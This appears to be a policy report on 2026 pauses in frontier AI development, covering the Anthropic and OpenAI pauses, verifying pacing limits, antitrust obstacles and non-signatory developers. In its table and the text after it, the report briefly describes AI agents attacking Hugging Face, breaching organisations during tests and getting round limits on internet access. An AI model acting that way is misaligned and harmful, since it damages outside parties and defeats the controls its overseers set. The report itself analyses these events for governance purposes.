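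The race to the top also depends on people noticing what companies do. Protecting model weights is valuable, but outsiders mostly can't see it, and it was the 2023 signatories' weakest area. People can see when a company slows down, but doing so is expensive, and a recruit might admire the company for it and still prefer to work for one that is ahead. There is therefore good reason to expect the race to the top to improve testing and publication more than it slows development.

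### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 without any agreement that the other would do so.

| Pause | What came before it | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August: some reinforcement learning | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August: external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
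| OpenAI, September: training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent got round limits on its internet access | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November: initial training of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks |

Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported in July (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The company moved resources into safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, later said it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

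OpenAI had its own good reasons to stop. Another attack could bring lawsuits and new restrictions, and a company that cannot contain its agents during tests will struggle to sell them. The summer's incidents may have moved OpenAI closer to the high-risk end of Han and colleagues' model, where teams choose safety without an agreement. A company has much less reason to pause to prevent harm that would mainly affect other people.

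Not all competitors waited for OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause and ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a later Washington Post observation that both companies had kept releasing advanced models. New releases are imperfect evidence that nobody slowed down, because a model released in September had finished most of its training earlier. But they show that OpenAI could expect to lose ground by pausing. OpenAI said in November that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

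Anthropic's delay in November is the best evidence that a developer can hold back without an agreement or an accident prompting it. The company moved the start of initial training from November to January and said it would extend the delay if its safety and security work was not good enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

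Outsiders cannot easily check the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, they saw neither the original start date nor the plan behind it. However, Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also warned investors there that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. Anthropic wanted the extra time partly to protect its model weights from theft, which is in its commercial interest whatever other developers do. It also released two new models on 9 November, so the delay did not stop it from selling its latest work.

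Amodei wrote in October that the company had kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, before the summer's incidents, and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. If his estimate is right, this was a larger sacrifice than six weeks of training time. The sacrifice was only partial, because members of an Anthropic security consortium could use a preview of the model in the meantime.

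In November, Anthropic also adopted a waiting period of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Even if it took six more generations of models to reach a critical level once AI was improving itself, which he considers optimistic, the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks. Amodei calls the period a small first step and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would add about 12 to 18 months over six generations.

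The difference between those figures roughly indicates how much further Anthropic would go if others had to do the same. Developers' unilateral pauses have lasted weeks or a few months, and most followed an accident. A company with a comfortable lead can pause more easily, which is consistent with Anthropic's February policy. No developer has yet slowed down for long while a close competitor moved ahead.

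### Checking that competitors comply

A shared limit needs a measure that every developer can apply and competitors can trust. OpenAI suggested using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and better models have lower perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

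Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is hard partly because developers divide text into units differently and may test their models on different texts. A developer could also stay within a perplexity limit while making its model more capable in ways the measure does not detect. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

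In its essay, OpenAI named nobody to verify the limits and set no penalty for breaking them. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company promised to publish its own perplexity figures, although they are commercially sensitive. That is a real concession, but OpenAI could not use those figures to tell whether a competitor had cheated.

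Embedded evaluators could help. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. In principle, it could tell each company whether the other had kept to a limit without revealing how either trains its models. Neither company's current arrangement includes this, and METR would need much fuller access at OpenAI to give such an assurance.

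### What competition law allows

Amodei said in a footnote that some coordination might need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of Amodei's proposal within hours (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026). About a week later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action alleging that the developers had illegally agreed to slow AI development (Slashdot, *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement*, 2026).

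The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. American courts do not usually infer one merely because competitors behave alike, and several executives who praise an essay have not necessarily agreed to do anything. But the suit shows the risk developers would run if they made a formal pact.

The outcome of a case against such a pact would probably depend on how the court classified it. Holland & Knight think that a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output, but that a court would weigh the benefits and harms of a restriction that was part of a legitimate collaboration. A joint promise to slow capability development looks like a bare restriction on output. Companies that jointly fund safety research but each set their own development timetable are in a much better legal position. An existing law on cooperative research gives such projects limited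 protection.

Even without an antitrust exemption, each developer may pause by itself, publish its safety rules and admit evaluators. Developers can also lobby jointly for a law, since American antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government. Altman said in September that developers did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start reassuring the public. The unsolved legal problem is whether competitors may promise each other to limit training or the use of AI in research.

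European law raises similar difficulties. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks developers may be able to discuss common safety standards if they do not stop newcomers from entering or expanding. He distinguishes this from coordination meant to limit output or protect established firms. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. Although the carmakers held back a technology that reduced harm, while a pacing agreement would hold back one that might cause it, the case shows that an agreement about technical development can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price.

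American authorities have given little guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the official guidelines in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, later said this had left millions of businesses "in the dark". His agency and the Department of Justice asked for public comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had issued none by the summer, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral. One group proposed protecting research collaborations whose members hold up to 25% of the market. The members of an agreement among all the leading AI developers would almost certainly hold more than that.

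Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells a company whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that even guidance should not let agencies trade competition against other public goals, because the Supreme Court had arguably ruled this out in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

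A favourable letter would not prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers'. A law imposing the same limit on every developer would avoid most of the problem, since the companies would be obeying the government and not each other. It would also remove the need for the exemption that Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call a ruse. Anthropic now asks for such a law. OpenAI's November proposal relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role, so it is more exposed to an antitrust challenge than Anthropic's. But OpenAI also supports federal safety rules, which suggests that it isn't just seeking an excuse for inaction by proposing an agreement it expects the courts to forbid.

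### Developers outside the agreement

Even a lawful agreement might cover only some developers. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* stresses how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to accept the same method of pacing. Meta saw no need for a joint slowdown, and American companies cannot bind Chinese ones.

If signatories slow down while outside developers keep their usual pace, the time they gain for safety work before the others catch up equals their initial lead, however gently they slow down. Suppose that lead is four months, which is roughly Mozilla's estimate of how far the best open-weight models are behind. If the signatories slow to three-quarters of their former pace, the gap closes in 16 months. They make 12 months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain four months. If they slow to half their former pace, the gap closes in eight months and they again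 gain four.

Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two". On these assumptions, the signatories could not gain that much time and stay ahead unless the outsiders slowed down too. The assumptions may be too pessimistic. Developers often have better models internally than they have released, so their true lead may be longer than four months. Outsiders who copy the leaders' models would also have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, preventing the theft of models and limiting unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's model.

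These measures make it harder to persuade China to accept a limit of its own. It has little reason to accept one that would keep it permanently behind, especially if the United States keeps restricting its access to chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Xi called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

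The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would let each side learn of the other's accidents sooner, though it would not commit either to slow down.
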